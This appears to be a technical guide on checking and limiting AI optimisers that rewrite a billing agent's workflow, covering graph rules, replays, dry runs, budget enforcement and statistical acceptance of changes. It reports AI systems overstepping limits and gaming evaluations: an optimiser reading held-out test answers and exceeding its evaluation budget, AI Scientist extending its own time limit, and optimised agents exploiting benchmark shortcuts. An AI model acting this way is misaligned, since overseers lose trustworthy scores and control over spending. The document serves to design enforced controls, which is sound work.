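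Editing adds, removes or rewires nodes during a run, perhaps because a tool has failed. Xavier and colleagues warn that guarantees from before deployment may no longer hold for the changed graph unless it is verified again. The harness has to pause after each edit and check the new graph before continuing. It also has to account for steps the run has already completed. If the checker approved a $40 refund and an edit then sends the draft back for recalculation, the old approval shouldn't count for the new amount. Yue and colleagues add that such systems need stopping rules, such as a cap on edits and a test for repeated states, because a run could otherwise revise its plan indefinitely.

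They recommend the least freedom that the work requires. Billing tickets are repetitive, so a fixed graph with a few branches is probably enough.

### Schemas, types and limits on values

The simplest check compares the new file with a schema, which lists the permitted settings and the type of each value. The schema should reject unknown names, because if an agent writes `aproval_required: true`, many programs ignore the misspelt line and use the default, which may be `false`.

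The next checks enforce limits on values, such as a timeout between 1 and 300 seconds or a model from an approved list. A timeout of 0 needs special care because some programs treat it as "no timeout". Some limits have to cover two settings together, since 20 retries and a 300-second timeout may each be acceptable alone but together hold up one ticket for more than an hour and a half. Optimisers must also be unable to change budget limits, which the next section covers.

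Schemas and limits can't catch a value that is valid but wrong, such as a grace period of 3 days. Xu and Legunsen cite studies in which such values made up 46.3% to 61.9% of the misconfigurations that affected production. They also cite Facebook's finding that 22% of its configuration incidents came from valid changes that exposed a bug in the code. Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* notes that a changed setting can expose a bug within seconds. After checking the limits, the gate should therefore run the program's existing tests with the new values.

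### Rules for the graph

Three rules cover most of what a billing team needs to know about a graph's structure:

- Every path from the start to a write action passes a verifier.
- Every loop has a cap.
- The tools that a run can reach are a subset of the permitted tools.

A program can check the first rule without running the agent. Xavier and colleagues' checker deletes the approval nodes from a copy of the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, the graph breaks the rule, and the checker prints the path. They wrote this check for human approval, but it works for any verifier. *PolicyGuide* (2026) builds the rule into the graph by placing a single authorisation node in front of each write tool. Everything the company's policy requires comes before that node, and a check that the write succeeded comes after it.

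Xavier and colleagues check loops by testing whether every reachable node has some path to an exit. This finds agents that can only pass work around in a circle, but a loop with an exit can still run forever if the model never takes the exit. A stricter check deletes every edge that has a counter limiting its use, then looks for any remaining cycles, which have no limit on how many times they can repeat.

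If T(v) is the set of tools at node v, v₀ is the start and P is the set of permitted tools, the third rule is

⋃ T(v) ⊆ P, taken over every node v reachable from v₀

This works only if each node's declared tools match the tools it can use. A node that is declared as "run tests" but has access to a general shell can do anything the shell can.

Xavier and colleagues tried their tool on 18 small workflows that they had written themselves, partly to include known faults. Five had structural defects and ten had no human approval step, but because of how the workflows were chosen, these counts don't measure how common such faults are in practice. More usefully, in one workflow the static search found a missing review step that ten random simulated runs had not exposed.

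In graphs built with the LangGraph framework, the tool identifies a human approval step by the word "human" in the node's name, so an ordinary model call with that word in its name would presumably count as approval. This weakness matters for agents that edit themselves. The gate should instead take each node's type from a register that the agent can't edit.

### A shortcut around the verifier

Here is a refund workflow with five nodes: read the ticket (R), draft the refund (D), verify the draft (V), pay the refund (P) and close the ticket (C). Its edges are

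R → D, D → V, V → P, V → D, P → C

The edge V → D returns a rejected draft, at most three times. An optimiser proposes adding an edge, D → P, for refunds under $50. Its stated reason is that the verifier almost never rejects small refunds and accounts for a third of the cost.

The output tests run 20 sample tickets and compare each ticket's refund and final status with the expected values. The drafts happen to be correct on all 20, so the results are the same with or without the verifier. The new version is also cheaper.

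The check for the path rule deletes V and its edges, then searches from R. On the old graph, only R → D and P → C remain, so the search stops at D and the rule passes. On the new graph, R → D, D → P and P → C remain, so the search reaches P and the rule fails.

| Check | Old graph | New graph |
|---|---|---|
| Output tests on 20 tickets | Pass | Pass |
| Tests of each node alone | Pass | Pass |
| The graph contains a verifier | Pass | Pass |
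| Every loop has a cap | Pass | Pass |
| Reachable tools are permitted | Pass | Pass |
| Every path to payment passes the verifier | Pass | Fail: R → D → P |

A simple rule that the graph must contain a verifier doesn't help for the case in the third row.

If the optimiser is right about small refunds, a person can change the rule to exempt them, which puts the exemption on record. The $50 limit then needs its own check, because a later edit could raise it to $5,000 and leave nearly all refunds unverified without changing the graph's nodes or edges.

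The path search ignores conditions, so it would also reject a shortcut for refunds below $0, even though no ticket ever takes it. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge this kind of false alarm but haven't measured how often it happens. For payments, a few false alarms seem acceptable.

A graph can pass the rule even if the verifier didn't check the right thing. If another node changes the amount between V and P, every path still goes through V, but the amount paid is no longer the amount verified. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a stronger check, in which each step has conditions that must hold before it and others that should hold after it. A program checks that earlier steps establish the conditions the next step needs, such as "the amount to be paid is the amount verified". The method assumes that a model given suitable input can produce output that meets its specification, so it tests how the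 steps fit together, and the quality of each step needs separate tests.

### Replaying recorded tasks

Graph rules don't cover prompts or model choices. A team can test changes to those by replaying old tasks under the new configuration. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a mode that runs the agent with a new model or prompt but gives it recorded tool results, so it doesn't contact any live system. A report then compares the agent's observations, inferences and final verdict with the originals.

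If the new version makes a call that the old one never made, the record contains no response to it. Khatchadourian (2026) says in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a replay needs an explicit rule for such calls. A cautious rule would send the case to a person, since returning an empty result could make the agent look worse or better than it is.

The team also has to choose what to compare, because runs that reach the same final decision can differ in their tool calls. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs on synthetic financial tasks. On cases about faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, reached the same decision in all three runs 84% of the time, but called its tools in the same order only 26% of the time. In one case, all three runs quarantined a trade with a negative price, but only one recorded a call to escalate the problem to a person.

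Requiring the same sequence of calls would cause constant false alarms, because the order varies even when nothing has changed. The old configuration therefore needs as many repeated runs as the new one. Khatchadourian shows why with an agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. The chance that all its runs agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% for three runs, but only about 43% for eight. For the billing agent, it makes sense to require the same refund and a call to the verifier before payment, and to ignore the order of its lookups.

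A replay that takes every step from the record can be useless for testing a fix. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe an agent that mistakes a sum of money for a number of shares and sells about $190,000 of stock when the request was for about $1,000. If the replay takes the trading tool's response from the record, it shows the bad sale whether or not someone has fixed the tool. Their system runs the changed part live and takes the other steps from the record.

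Chawla and Koul tried both methods on six recorded failures. The fully recorded replay rejected the faulty code, the repaired code and harmless edits, while running the tool live gave the right verdict each time. They then made 192 mutants of the repaired tools. The live tests caught 51 and the fully recorded ones caught none. No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the others, because each recording contains only one input. The failures were short, and the researchers wrote both the failures and the tests and simulated the models, so the study shows that the method works but does not measure how many faults it would find in practice.

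For a rewired graph, the scheduler is the part that has to run live. Chawla and Koul's system also raises an error if a recorded step occurs more or fewer times than before. In the refund example, this would catch the missing call to V, but only if one of the recorded refunds was under $50. The system doesn't detect when two steps swap places, because the counts stay the same.

### Dry runs with write actions disabled

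A dry run sends new tasks through the complete new version with write actions disabled. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) explains that live production tools are unsuitable for large tests because they limit the number of requests, they often have no separate test environment, and a mistake can change real customers' data.

When a dry run disables writes, the tools must still return something when the agent attempts one. If the payment tool returns an error, the agent follows its error branch and the rest of the graph goes untested. If the tool reports success without issuing the refund, the agent may look up the refund, find nothing and issue it again. A realistic dry run therefore needs a stand-in service that records the refund and returns it in later lookups.

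*ClawsBench* (2026) built stand-ins of this kind for Gmail, Slack and three other office services. It saves a copy of each database before a task, then compares the final state with the expected one. Its developers also compared the stand-ins with recorded responses from real accounts, which led them to fix 11 recurring types of bug and document 65 quirks of the real services. A team that writes its own stand-in without comparing it with the real service should expect similar bugs. The customer-support benchmark instead has a language model write the tools' responses to fit each scenario. This is more flexible, but the model could invent behaviour that the real tool doesn't have.

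The final comparison should include changes that nobody asked about. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an approved database update that succeeds but also leaves a notification nobody approved. Before a run may continue, the paper's system collects all lasting changes within a controlled boundary and compares them with what the application approved. On 206 business tasks, it blocked every incorrect change tested and let all the correct runs finish. A dry run of the refund workflow should likewise list every changed record and every queued email, as well as the refund itself.

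### How expressive the graph should be

All of these checks get harder as graphs become more flexible, which Yue and colleagues describe as one of the clearest tensions in the field. Loops, rich conditions and agents that create other agents let a system handle tasks its designers didn't foresee, but they are hard to check before a run. A restricted format with typed nodes is easy to check but may exclude the best design.

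A graph is also easier to check when the team writes it in a plain text file or a typed format, where every edge is explicit. In ordinary code, the graph is implicit in the program's control flow, and a tool has to reconstruct it before it can check anything. A general coding agent is even harder to check, because its graph may have only two nodes, a model and a shell, with a loop between them. Every write action is then one step from the model, so the path rule always fails, and the control has to be placed around the shell itself.

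For most systems that handle money or customer data, a mixed design seems best. The part that reads, searches and drafts can be as flexible as the task requires, and may even rewrite itself during a run, as long as it holds no write tools. The last few nodes, from the verifier to the payment, are fixed, so no admissible edit can change them. The harness then only needs to check that the flexible part connects to the fixed part at the verifier and nowhere else. In the refund workflow, an optimiser could replace R and D with 20 nodes of its own design, and D → P would still be impossible.

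## Limits on optimisers that can change tool access and budgets

Keeping the last nodes of the refund workflow fixed stops an optimiser from bypassing the verifier, but it doesn't limit the resources the rest of the agent uses. Suppose the billing agent may make 20 tool calls per ticket, and an optimiser rewrites its prompts and code to raise the share of tickets it resolves. If the optimiser can also write to the settings file, it can raise the limit to 60.

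People often confuse the search budget, which the optimiser may spend on trying and scoring candidates, with the run budget, which the billing agent may spend on one ticket. The company pays for the search once, but it pays for a larger run budget on every later ticket. At 10,000 tickets a month, an extra $0.17 per ticket comes to $1,700 a month.

### Why limits drift upwards

If the score counts only resolved tickets, a candidate with a higher call limit will usually do at least as well as the same candidate with a lower one. An agent that needs 12 calls can still stop at 12 when the limit is 60, and an agent that used to run out at 20 can keep working. The optimiser keeps whichever candidate scores best, so the limit rises. This would happen even if the optimiser made its changes at random, so a raised limit is no evidence that it meant to evade control.

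An optimiser that can change an agent's call limit will gradually raise it as long as extra calls help on average. Extra calls sometimes make the agent worse, for example by filling its context with irrelevant material.

In 2024, Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs machine-learning experiments, had tried to extend its own time limit instead of making a slow experiment faster.

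An optimiser can also raise spending without changing any settings. It can tell the agent to check each answer three times, add retries after errors, or start sub-agents that make their own calls. A program outside the agent therefore has to count what the agent uses, even if the settings file is locked.

### Three ways to write the objective

Let h be the target agent's harness and b its run budget. S(h, b) is the share of tasks the agent completes, and C(h, b) is its average cost per task in dollars.

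- **Unconstrained:** choose h and b to maximise S(h, b).
- **With a cost penalty:** choose h and b to maximise S(h, b) − λ·C(h, b).
- **With hard limits:** choose h and b to maximise S(h, b), subject to b ≤ B_run and n ≤ B_search, where n is the number of evaluations so far and a program outside the optimiser's reach enforces both limits.

The unconstrained version produces the drift described above. In the penalised version, λ sets the exchange rate between money and success. If a resolved ticket is worth $4 to the company, λ is 1/4, and a change that adds $0.10 to the cost of each ticket has to raise the share of tickets resolved by at least 2.5 percentage points. The penalty lets the optimiser make extra calls whenever they are worth the price, which a hard limit can't do.

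However, a penalty on average cost doesn't stop a single ticket from looping for hours and costing $50. SICA's utility function also stops deducting points for cost at $10 per problem, so spending $50 is penalised no more than spending $10. The optimiser must not be able to edit λ, the price list or the cost meter, since it could turn off the penalty by setting every price to zero.

A hard limit controls the worst case but doesn't reward the optimiser for staying below it. For the billing agent, it makes sense to combine a hard limit on each budget with a penalty on resource use when choosing between candidates. Both require recording resource use alongside the scores. *RRSI* (2026), which describes a method for evolving harnesses, measures the number of tokens the model uses per task as well as success.

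The search budget affects both the cost of the search and how far the winning score can be trusted. Suppose an optimiser tests several candidates on 100 tasks each, and every candidate has a true success rate of 50%. Chance typically moves each score by about 5 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of 8 will score about 7 points above its true rate on average, and the best of 32 about 10 points above. Two optimisers with different search budgets therefore can't be compared by their best search scores.

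### How VeRO enforces its limits

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that surrounds a coding agent while that agent optimises another. Its objective is close to the hard-limit version above. The optimiser looks for the best agent within a restricted set, using at most B evaluations. The restrictions cover which models, APIs and software development kits the target may use, and which files the optimiser may touch. Without them, the optimiser could raise the score simply by switching the target to a stronger model.

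A typical round works like this:

1. The optimiser reads training tasks and records of earlier runs through viewing tools, which refuse to show the held-out test data.
2. It edits the target agent. File rules confine its edits to permitted parts of the project and protect the tests, the reference answers and the evaluation code.
3. VeRO saves each change automatically as a snapshot in Git, so the optimiser can return to any earlier version.
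4. To get a score, the optimiser submits a request that names a snapshot and a set of tasks. The evaluator runs that snapshot with fixed versions of all outside packages, stores the results and deducts the evaluation from the budget.
5. Once the budget is gone, the evaluator refuses further requests.

In the main study, Ursekar and colleagues ran each of eight optimiser configurations three times on each of five benchmarks, for a total of 120 experiments. Each experiment had a budget of eight evaluations. One evaluation runs the target agent on a whole training or validation set, so the budget allowed roughly 400 to 800 runs. The target agent always used GPT-4.1 mini.

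The average score rose from 0.50 to between 0.52 and 0.61, depending on the optimiser. Tasks that need tools gained most. The best configurations raised the score for customer service in a simulated shop from 0.38 to 0.55, while the mathematics score stayed near its starting value of 0.87.

Ursekar and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that VeRO is necessary for real gains. Claude Code reached 0.53 without VeRO's tools and 0.55 with them. The 0.61 came from a different coding agent, which the researchers built, so the difference between the agents may explain much of the higher result. The study does show that optimisers can make progress under strict limits.

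Larger search budgets helped on only some tasks. As the budget increased from 2 to 32 evaluations, the customer-service score rose from 0.41 to 0.53, while scores on mathematics and science questions barely changed. On GAIA, a set of multi-step research questions, the score peaked at 8 evaluations and was lower at 32, but the drop was about two of 87 questions.

VeRO's budget doesn't include the tokens that the optimiser uses between evaluations or the cost of running the finished agent. Ursekar and colleagues set a time limit for the target agent but didn't penalise slowness within it. In a separate case study, one optimiser added aggressive retries and several rounds of checking. The agent's average time per question rose from 26.6 to 107.8 seconds and its accuracy on 890 factual questions rose from 64.7% to 70.3%, so a search that ranked agents only by accuracy would select the slower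 version. On a smaller set of questions, the slower version scored 88.9%, but another optimised version matched it at 24.2 seconds per question.

### What happened without enforcement

*VeRO* reports a test of one optimiser without the file rules or the evaluator that counts requests (Appendix A.5). The optimiser, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, was told to improve an agent that answers graduate-level science questions. Its written instructions allowed eight evaluations on the training set and forbade it to look at test questions or change the evaluation code, but no program enforced these limits.

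While waiting for an evaluation to finish, the optimiser inspected the dataset's structure and displayed a test question with its answer. It later looked at more test questions. It also exceeded its search budget. It reported ten training evaluations, nine of them distinct, but treated this as within the limit of eight because one version had appeared in both rounds.

A second model reviewed the record and flagged ten violations, four for reading test data and six for exceeding the budget. There were fewer than ten separate violations, because all six budget flags refer to one overrun that the optimiser kept mentioning in later messages, and two of the test-data flags refer to the same reading of the data. The instructions were also confusing, since they allowed eight evaluations on a validation set that didn't exist.

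A single run is weak evidence of how often optimisers break such rules, and Ursekar and colleagues don't show that the leaked answers improved the final score. But the run is a good example of how a written budget fails. The optimiser didn't hide its count. It interpreted the budget as allowing nine requests, and nothing stopped it from making the ninth, which an evaluator that counts requests would have refused.

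### Metering the money or restricting the edits

In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave coding agents much more freedom. Their optimisers, which ran on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, could change the target's prompts, code, tools and reasoning effort. The target's model was fixed for the final test. Each optimiser had a search budget of $5, $10 or $25, which covered its own model calls and those the target made during the search. A proxy measured token use and blocked web access.

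Measuring search spending in dollars includes the optimiser's own calls, which VeRO's count misses. Those calls took about two thirds of the money in *AGL-SKILL*, but the share can be much smaller. In one of VeRO's case studies, on long command-line tasks, the optimiser cost about $3 per run, while testing the target once on all 89 tasks cost about $180. A search meter therefore needs to include both the optimiser's calls and the target's test runs.

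The optimisers could exceed their budgets. Those given $5 and no extra guidance spent more than that on average on four of the five benchmarks, and they averaged $6.46 on a spreadsheet benchmark. A meter can prevent overspending by reserving money before a batch starts. If a ticket may cost at most $0.50 and the optimiser is about to test 40 tickets, the meter sets aside $20 and later returns whatever the batch didn't use. If less than $20 is left, the batch doesn't start.

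The run budget had even less protection. The prompt asked the optimiser to minimise any increase in cost per run, yet the finished agents cost more than the baseline on three of the five benchmarks. The optimiser may still have followed the prompt, which allowed higher costs when the gain clearly justified them, and accuracy on the spreadsheet tasks rose from 28% to 69%. But the unoptimised agent ran at its default reasoning effort, so the comparison can't show how much any increase in effort contributed.

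Costs fell on the other two benchmarks, mostly because the optimised agents used shortcuts to avoid calling the model. In a simulated household, nearly every optimiser replaced the model with a fixed program written for that benchmark. On a mathematics test, most of the optimised agents answered some questions from patterns in the answer choices. A cost penalty would have rewarded these shortcuts even more, so it can't replace held-out tests on different kinds of task.

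Li, Li and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind *ENVOPT*) restrict the edits instead in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*. Their system, Growing Harness, records which functions run during each failed task. The optimiser may change the main function and those that ran, and it may add helper functions, with a limit of ten changed or new functions at a time. It can't delete existing functions or change the interfaces to the model and the tools. Before testing, a program rejects any candidate that breaks these rules. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a related restriction, in which the number of new lines allowed shrinks each round.

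The target could make at most 50 model calls per task. Cost was not a factor in choosing the best version, but the finished agents still cost 74% to 99% less than an ordinary tool-calling agent on the same models. On a search benchmark, the version with the largest model completed 49% of tasks with 6 calls per task, compared with 40% and about 33 calls for the ordinary agent. Li and colleagues had told the optimiser to turn repeated decisions into code, which reduced the need for calls. So choosing versions only by score won't always produce agents that use their full call allowance, at least if the optimiser's instructions favour designs that need fewer calls.

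The restrictions may even have helped the search. Success fell from 36% to 18% without the function records, the limits on which functions the optimiser could change, and the cap of ten. The difference was nine tasks out of 50, from one search under each condition, and it doesn't show which of the three mattered.

Li and colleagues say that the harness enforces the limit of 50 calls, but the optimiser edits the harness. The fixed model interface should protect the call counter, though a proxy outside the harness would be a safer place for it.

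| | VeRO | AGL-SKILL | Growing Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search budget | Eight evaluations in the main study | $5, $10 or $25, with the optimiser's own calls included | Five repair attempts per failed task |
| Run budget | A time limit | A request to keep cost increases small | 50 model calls and a time limit |
| Tools | The optimiser may change them within the permitted interfaces | The optimiser may change them | Fixed interfaces |
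| Code open to edits | Permitted files | The whole target agent | Functions that ran in failed tasks, plus new helpers |

The billing team could combine parts of all three. A proxy can meter the search in dollars and enforce a run budget for each ticket, shared by the agent and any sub-agents it starts. The same proxy can overwrite the model name and reasoning effort in each request, so changing either in the agent's code has no effect. VeRO's file rules and evaluator protect the scoring.

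### Separating the edit from the extra calls

Suppose the optimiser reports that its new version of the billing agent resolves 58% of tickets, up from 50%. The old version had a limit of 20 calls and the new one has 60. To find out what the edit contributed, the team also has to run the old version with 60 calls. (These figures are illustrative.)

| Version | Limit | Tickets resolved | Cost per ticket |
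|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 calls | 50% | $0.10 |
| Old | 60 calls | 57% | $0.27 |
| New | 60 calls | 58% | $0.27 |

The extra calls account for seven of the eight points and the edit for one, though that one point is uncertain. If the team ran each version on 500 separate tickets, chance alone would shift the difference by about 3 points. Running both versions on the same tickets reduces the noise, but probably not enough to confirm a one-point gain.

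The cost per resolved ticket rises from $0.10 / 0.50 = $0.20 to $0.27 / 0.58 = $0.47. The price of the additional successes is much higher, because the company pays $0.17 more on every ticket to resolve eight more in a hundred:

$0.17 / 0.08 ≈ $2.13 per additional resolved ticket

That may still be worthwhile if a person would otherwise spend ten minutes on the ticket. But the company could get nearly all the benefit by changing one number in the old version, without adding new code.

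The team should also test the new version with 20 calls. If it resolves 54% of tickets at that limit, the edit adds four points without any extra calls, and the best decision may be to accept the edit but keep the 20-call limit. Comparing the versions only at 60 calls would hide this gain, since the old version can make up for weaker instructions with more attempts.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, used a similar comparison to analyse published methods for evolving harnesses. They gave the original harness as much computation as the evolved one and removed any shortcuts they could find from the evolved harness. In 21 settings with a statistically significant gain on the tasks used for the search, extra computation accounted for 14% of the gain on average and overfitting for 54%. The remaining third is an upper limit on real improvement, because some shortcuts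 may have gone unnoticed.

The share of the gain due to extra computation varied a lot and was highest on a creativity benchmark that rewards a large pool of varied answers. On that benchmark, one original harness did better than its evolved version when given the same amount of computation. A framework that could edit only an instruction file, and not the control flow, showed no gain from extra computation there, but it showed no other significant gain either.

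When computation is matched by repeating runs, the method of combining those runs can affect the result. Ding and colleagues allow several methods, including a majority vote and "pass@10", which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. The billing agent could use a majority vote in practice, but pass@10 overstates the old version's performance unless the agent can reliably recognise the correct attempt.

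*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares harness evolution with simpler uses of the same total budget, such as making several independent attempts or revising one attempt repeatedly. Ding and colleagues report that evolution didn't reliably beat either.

The best counterexample is *DarwinX* (2026), which attributes its gain on a set of command-line tasks to the harness and not to computation. The evolved harness scored 83.2%, while a standard harness with the same model at a higher reasoning effort scored 78.0%. On 69 tasks that both the original and the evolved agent solved, the evolved agent took 13 turns and the original took 12. On six newly solved tasks, the evolved agent took 22 turns to the original's 11 and used about four times as many tokens. Using more turns and tokens only where they help is an improvement in design. However, the optimiser didn't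 start from the standard harness used in the comparison, and the direct test would be to let the original agent take 22 turns on those six tasks.

### Tools an agent makes for itself

Limits on tools can also prevent useful work. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple coding agent that had only a command-line shell, and encouraged it to write its own tools while it worked on a bug. The tools were small scripts, such as an editor that warns when it can't find the text to replace, or a program that displays library records in a readable form. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 70.6% to 75.4%.

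This approach has no search phase, whereas Xia and colleagues cite a cost of about $22,000 for one run of the *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The run budget stayed at 250 steps and $3 per bug, although average spending rose from $0.56 to $0.68. Extra spending probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since with GPT-5 the score rose from 65.0% to 68.4% while the average cost fell by a cent.

It is less clear that the tools themselves made the difference. On a sample of 50 bugs, the agent solved 31 without making tools and 32 when the initial prompt suggested making them. It solved 38 when it was also reminded after every step to consider whether a new tool would help, but it made only slightly more tools per bug. The reminders may have helped mainly by making the model reconsider its approach. GPT-5-Nano, a weak model, did worse when allowed to make tools. It often got stuck in a loop, and its score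 on the same sample fell from 44% to 14%.

All of these scripts ran through the shell that the agent already had. They made it better at using its existing access, but they didn't let it reach any file, network address or account that the shell couldn't reach. An agent can therefore write such tools freely inside a sandbox, with three precautions:

- The meter should count tokens, time and requests to outside services, because one script can pack 50 commands into a single tool call.
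- The permission scope has to cover combinations. If the billing agent may read customers' addresses and may also post on a public help page, a script can join the two, so the restriction has to apply to where the addresses may go.
- A tool that the agent keeps for later tickets is a change to its harness and has to pass the gate. Xia and colleagues discard the tools after each task.

Even a large gain in test score isn't enough to decide whether an agent should have a tool that connects it to something new. For example, web search might help the billing agent answer questions about foreign tax rules, which would raise its score. But it would also expose the agent to prompt injection, and it could leak customers' details in search queries. The test tickets measure the better answers but probably none of the new risks.

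Web access can also distort the score. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that an optimiser could copy answers from public versions of a benchmark and that VeRO doesn't guard against this.

### Handling a request for more access or a larger budget

An optimiser will sometimes correctly identify a limit as too low, and it needs a way to report this without being able to change the limit. The following procedure would work for the billing team.

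1. The optimiser writes the request to an ordinary file, as with any proposed change to settings. The request names the limit or tool, the current and proposed values, the kinds of ticket that need it, and the failed runs that support it. Meanwhile the optimiser continues with other work under the current limits.
2. A program sorts the request by what it would change: the search budget, the run budget, or what the agent can reach. It splits requests that combine these, so that a good case for more calls can't carry a new tool along with it. A script that uses only existing access needs no request.
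3. For a larger run budget, the evaluator tests the old and new versions at both the old and the proposed limit, on the same held-out tickets. It reports the success rate, the average and highest cost, and the price of each additional success. The higher limit applies only inside the test environment.
4. For a larger search budget, the optimiser has to show what its recent evaluations achieved. If the last ten produced no gain beyond chance, more of the same is unlikely to help. A team that grants the request should also use fresh held-out tickets for the final comparison.
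5. For a new tool, an engineer lists what it can read, change and contact, then looks for a narrower version. A copy of the relevant tax pages may do the job of web search. The evaluator tests the tool against a stand-in service and gives it to the old version of the agent too, which shows whether the benefit depends on the optimiser's edit.
6. The person responsible for the money or the data decides. For a change in spending, that could be whoever pays the model bill, but access to customer records needs the approval of whoever is responsible for them. If the same request comes back without new evidence, a program rejects it, so that the optimiser can't wear the reviewer down.
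7. If the answer is yes, that person changes the limit in the proxy or the permission scope, which the optimiser can't write to. The grant covers only the ticket types in the request and has an end date. The team then measures the accepted version again under the new limit, so that the optimiser's next candidate doesn't get credit for the extra calls.

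## Accepting, releasing and reversing a change

Suppose an optimiser has rewritten the billing agent's prompts, and the new version has passed its code tests and the graph rules. The gate still has to decide whether it is better than the version in use. The evaluator runs both on the same 200 held-out tickets with the same run budget. The old version resolves 120 and the new one 132, a gain of six points. (These figures are illustrative.)

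| | New version resolves the ticket | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version resolves the ticket | 110 | 10 |
| Old version fails | 22 | 58 |

### What a six-point gain is worth

Only the 32 tickets on which the versions disagree help to show which one is better. If the change made no difference, each of those tickets would be equally likely to go either way. The p-value is therefore the chance that 32 coin tosses come out at least as unevenly as 22 to 10, in either direction:

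p = 2 × [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + … + C(32,10)] / 2³² ≈ 0.05

Here C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k tickets out of 32. A useless change would produce a gap this large about one time in 20, but this does not mean that the change has a 95% chance of working. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. With 23 tickets fixed and 9 broken, p would be 0.02, and with 21 fixed and 11 broken, it would be 0.11. The true gain could plausibly be between about zero and 12 points.

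As with replays, the evaluator needs to run the old version repeatedly to see how much its results vary by chance. If two of those runs disagree on 25 of the 200 tickets, most of the 32 disagreements above are probably noise. Running every ticket several times under both versions reduces the noise but takes proportionally more compute.

### Choosing the best of 20 candidates

An optimiser rarely produces just one candidate. Suppose it produces 20 useless ones, and the gate tests each independently with a 5% chance of mistaking it for an improvement. The chance that at least one looks better is

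1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This calculation assumes a one-sided test, in which a useless candidate has a 5% chance of looking significantly better. The two-sided p-value above also counts candidates that look worse, so that chance is only about 2.5%, and the figure for 20 candidates falls to about 40%. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. In practice they aren't, because all the candidates face the same tickets and are usually compared with the same run of the old version. If the old version did badly by chance in that run, many candidates will look good at once.

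The winner's gain is also inflated, because choosing the highest score favors candidates that got lucky. If each candidate is no better than the old version but disagrees with it on 32 tickets, chance typically moves its score by √32 / 200, or 2.8 points, and the best of 20 would appear to gain about five points on average. A six-point gain is therefore fairly good evidence from a single planned test, but weak evidence from the best of 20.

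One remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, a one-sided test would then require the 32 disagreements to split at least 25 to 7. The correction works only if the count includes every candidate the optimiser tried, including those it dropped.

Testing the winner on fresh tickets is more reliable, because luck on the old tickets doesn't carry over. The team tests only one candidate this way, so the ordinary 5% threshold is enough. If the true gain is six points and the versions disagree as often as before, about 260 fresh tickets give a one-sided test an 80% chance of confirming the gain. A true gain of three points requires about 1,100. The tickets are no longer fresh if the winner fails and the team reuses them to test the runner-up.

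Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, describe SIFT, a self-improvement system whose searches produced winners of this kind. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used in the search, while the top scorers from two separate searches each solved 19. The researchers then ran all three agents three times on the full set of 89 tasks. The starting agent solved 26.0 on average, and the two winners solved 25.0 and 26.0. The apparent gain of 10 points had disappeared, even though the full set included the 50 search tasks. (The search also used shorter time limits, which may explain part of the difference.)

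### Inspecting the ten broken tickets

The average would rise by six points even if the 22 fixed tickets were routine questions about due dates and the ten broken ones included every refund in a foreign currency, leaving every customer abroad with the wrong refund.

The evaluator should first rerun the ten tickets several times under both versions. Some will recover, because they landed in this group partly by chance. A person then reads the remaining failures and looks for a common cause. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that helps by linking the steps of a recorded run to the parts of the harness that produced them. For example, it might trace a failed currency conversion to one rewritten tool description.

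If the team repairs that description, the repaired version is a new candidate and needs its own test. The team could also accept the change for domestic tickets only and keep the old version for the others. Some failures, such as a payment to the wrong customer, should block a change whatever its score. The team should list these failures before it sees the results, when nobody has a favourite candidate to defend.

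### How much evidence three systems require

Self-improving systems use very different criteria for accepting a change. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, which accepts a new version of an agent if it runs properly, without using benchmark scores. SIFT uses a language model to compare versions and tests the promising ones. *SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026) accepts a change only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks. The table gives one main result for each, but the scores can't be compared because they come from different benchmarks.

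| | ELITE | SIFT | SkillOpt-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that does the tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | o3-mini | GPT-5.5 |
| Tasks | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 225 programming exercises | A mathematics benchmark |
| Score before and after | 60.0% → 85.6% | 14.2% → 35.1% | 36.6% → 73.6% |
| Cost of the search | $8 and 4.9 hours | $87 or $150, as the paper gives both | Ten rounds, with a validation run for each candidate |

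In each round, ELITE proposes seven improvements and builds each one separately from the same parent. A program checks that the resulting versions compile, load and change only permitted files. A model then reads the versions that pass, decides which of their mechanisms fit together, and writes one combined version. That version must also pass smoke tests, which are short runs that check basic functions such as tool calls. If it fails, ELITE keeps the parent.

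Without these checks, ELITE's final agents scored 59.4% on the SWE-bench Pro tasks and did much worse than the starting agent on two other benchmarks. *Harmony Harness* (2026) explains why such checks should come before any scoring. Its agent's general error handler can hide a broken tool connection, and a whole generation of candidates then scores 0/0.

But a version that runs isn't necessarily better than the one it replaces. In one ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, five accepted updates raised the score from 60.0% to 86.7%, although two of them lowered it. That is acceptable in an experiment that uses only the final version, but a billing agent would be handling customers' tickets after each update.

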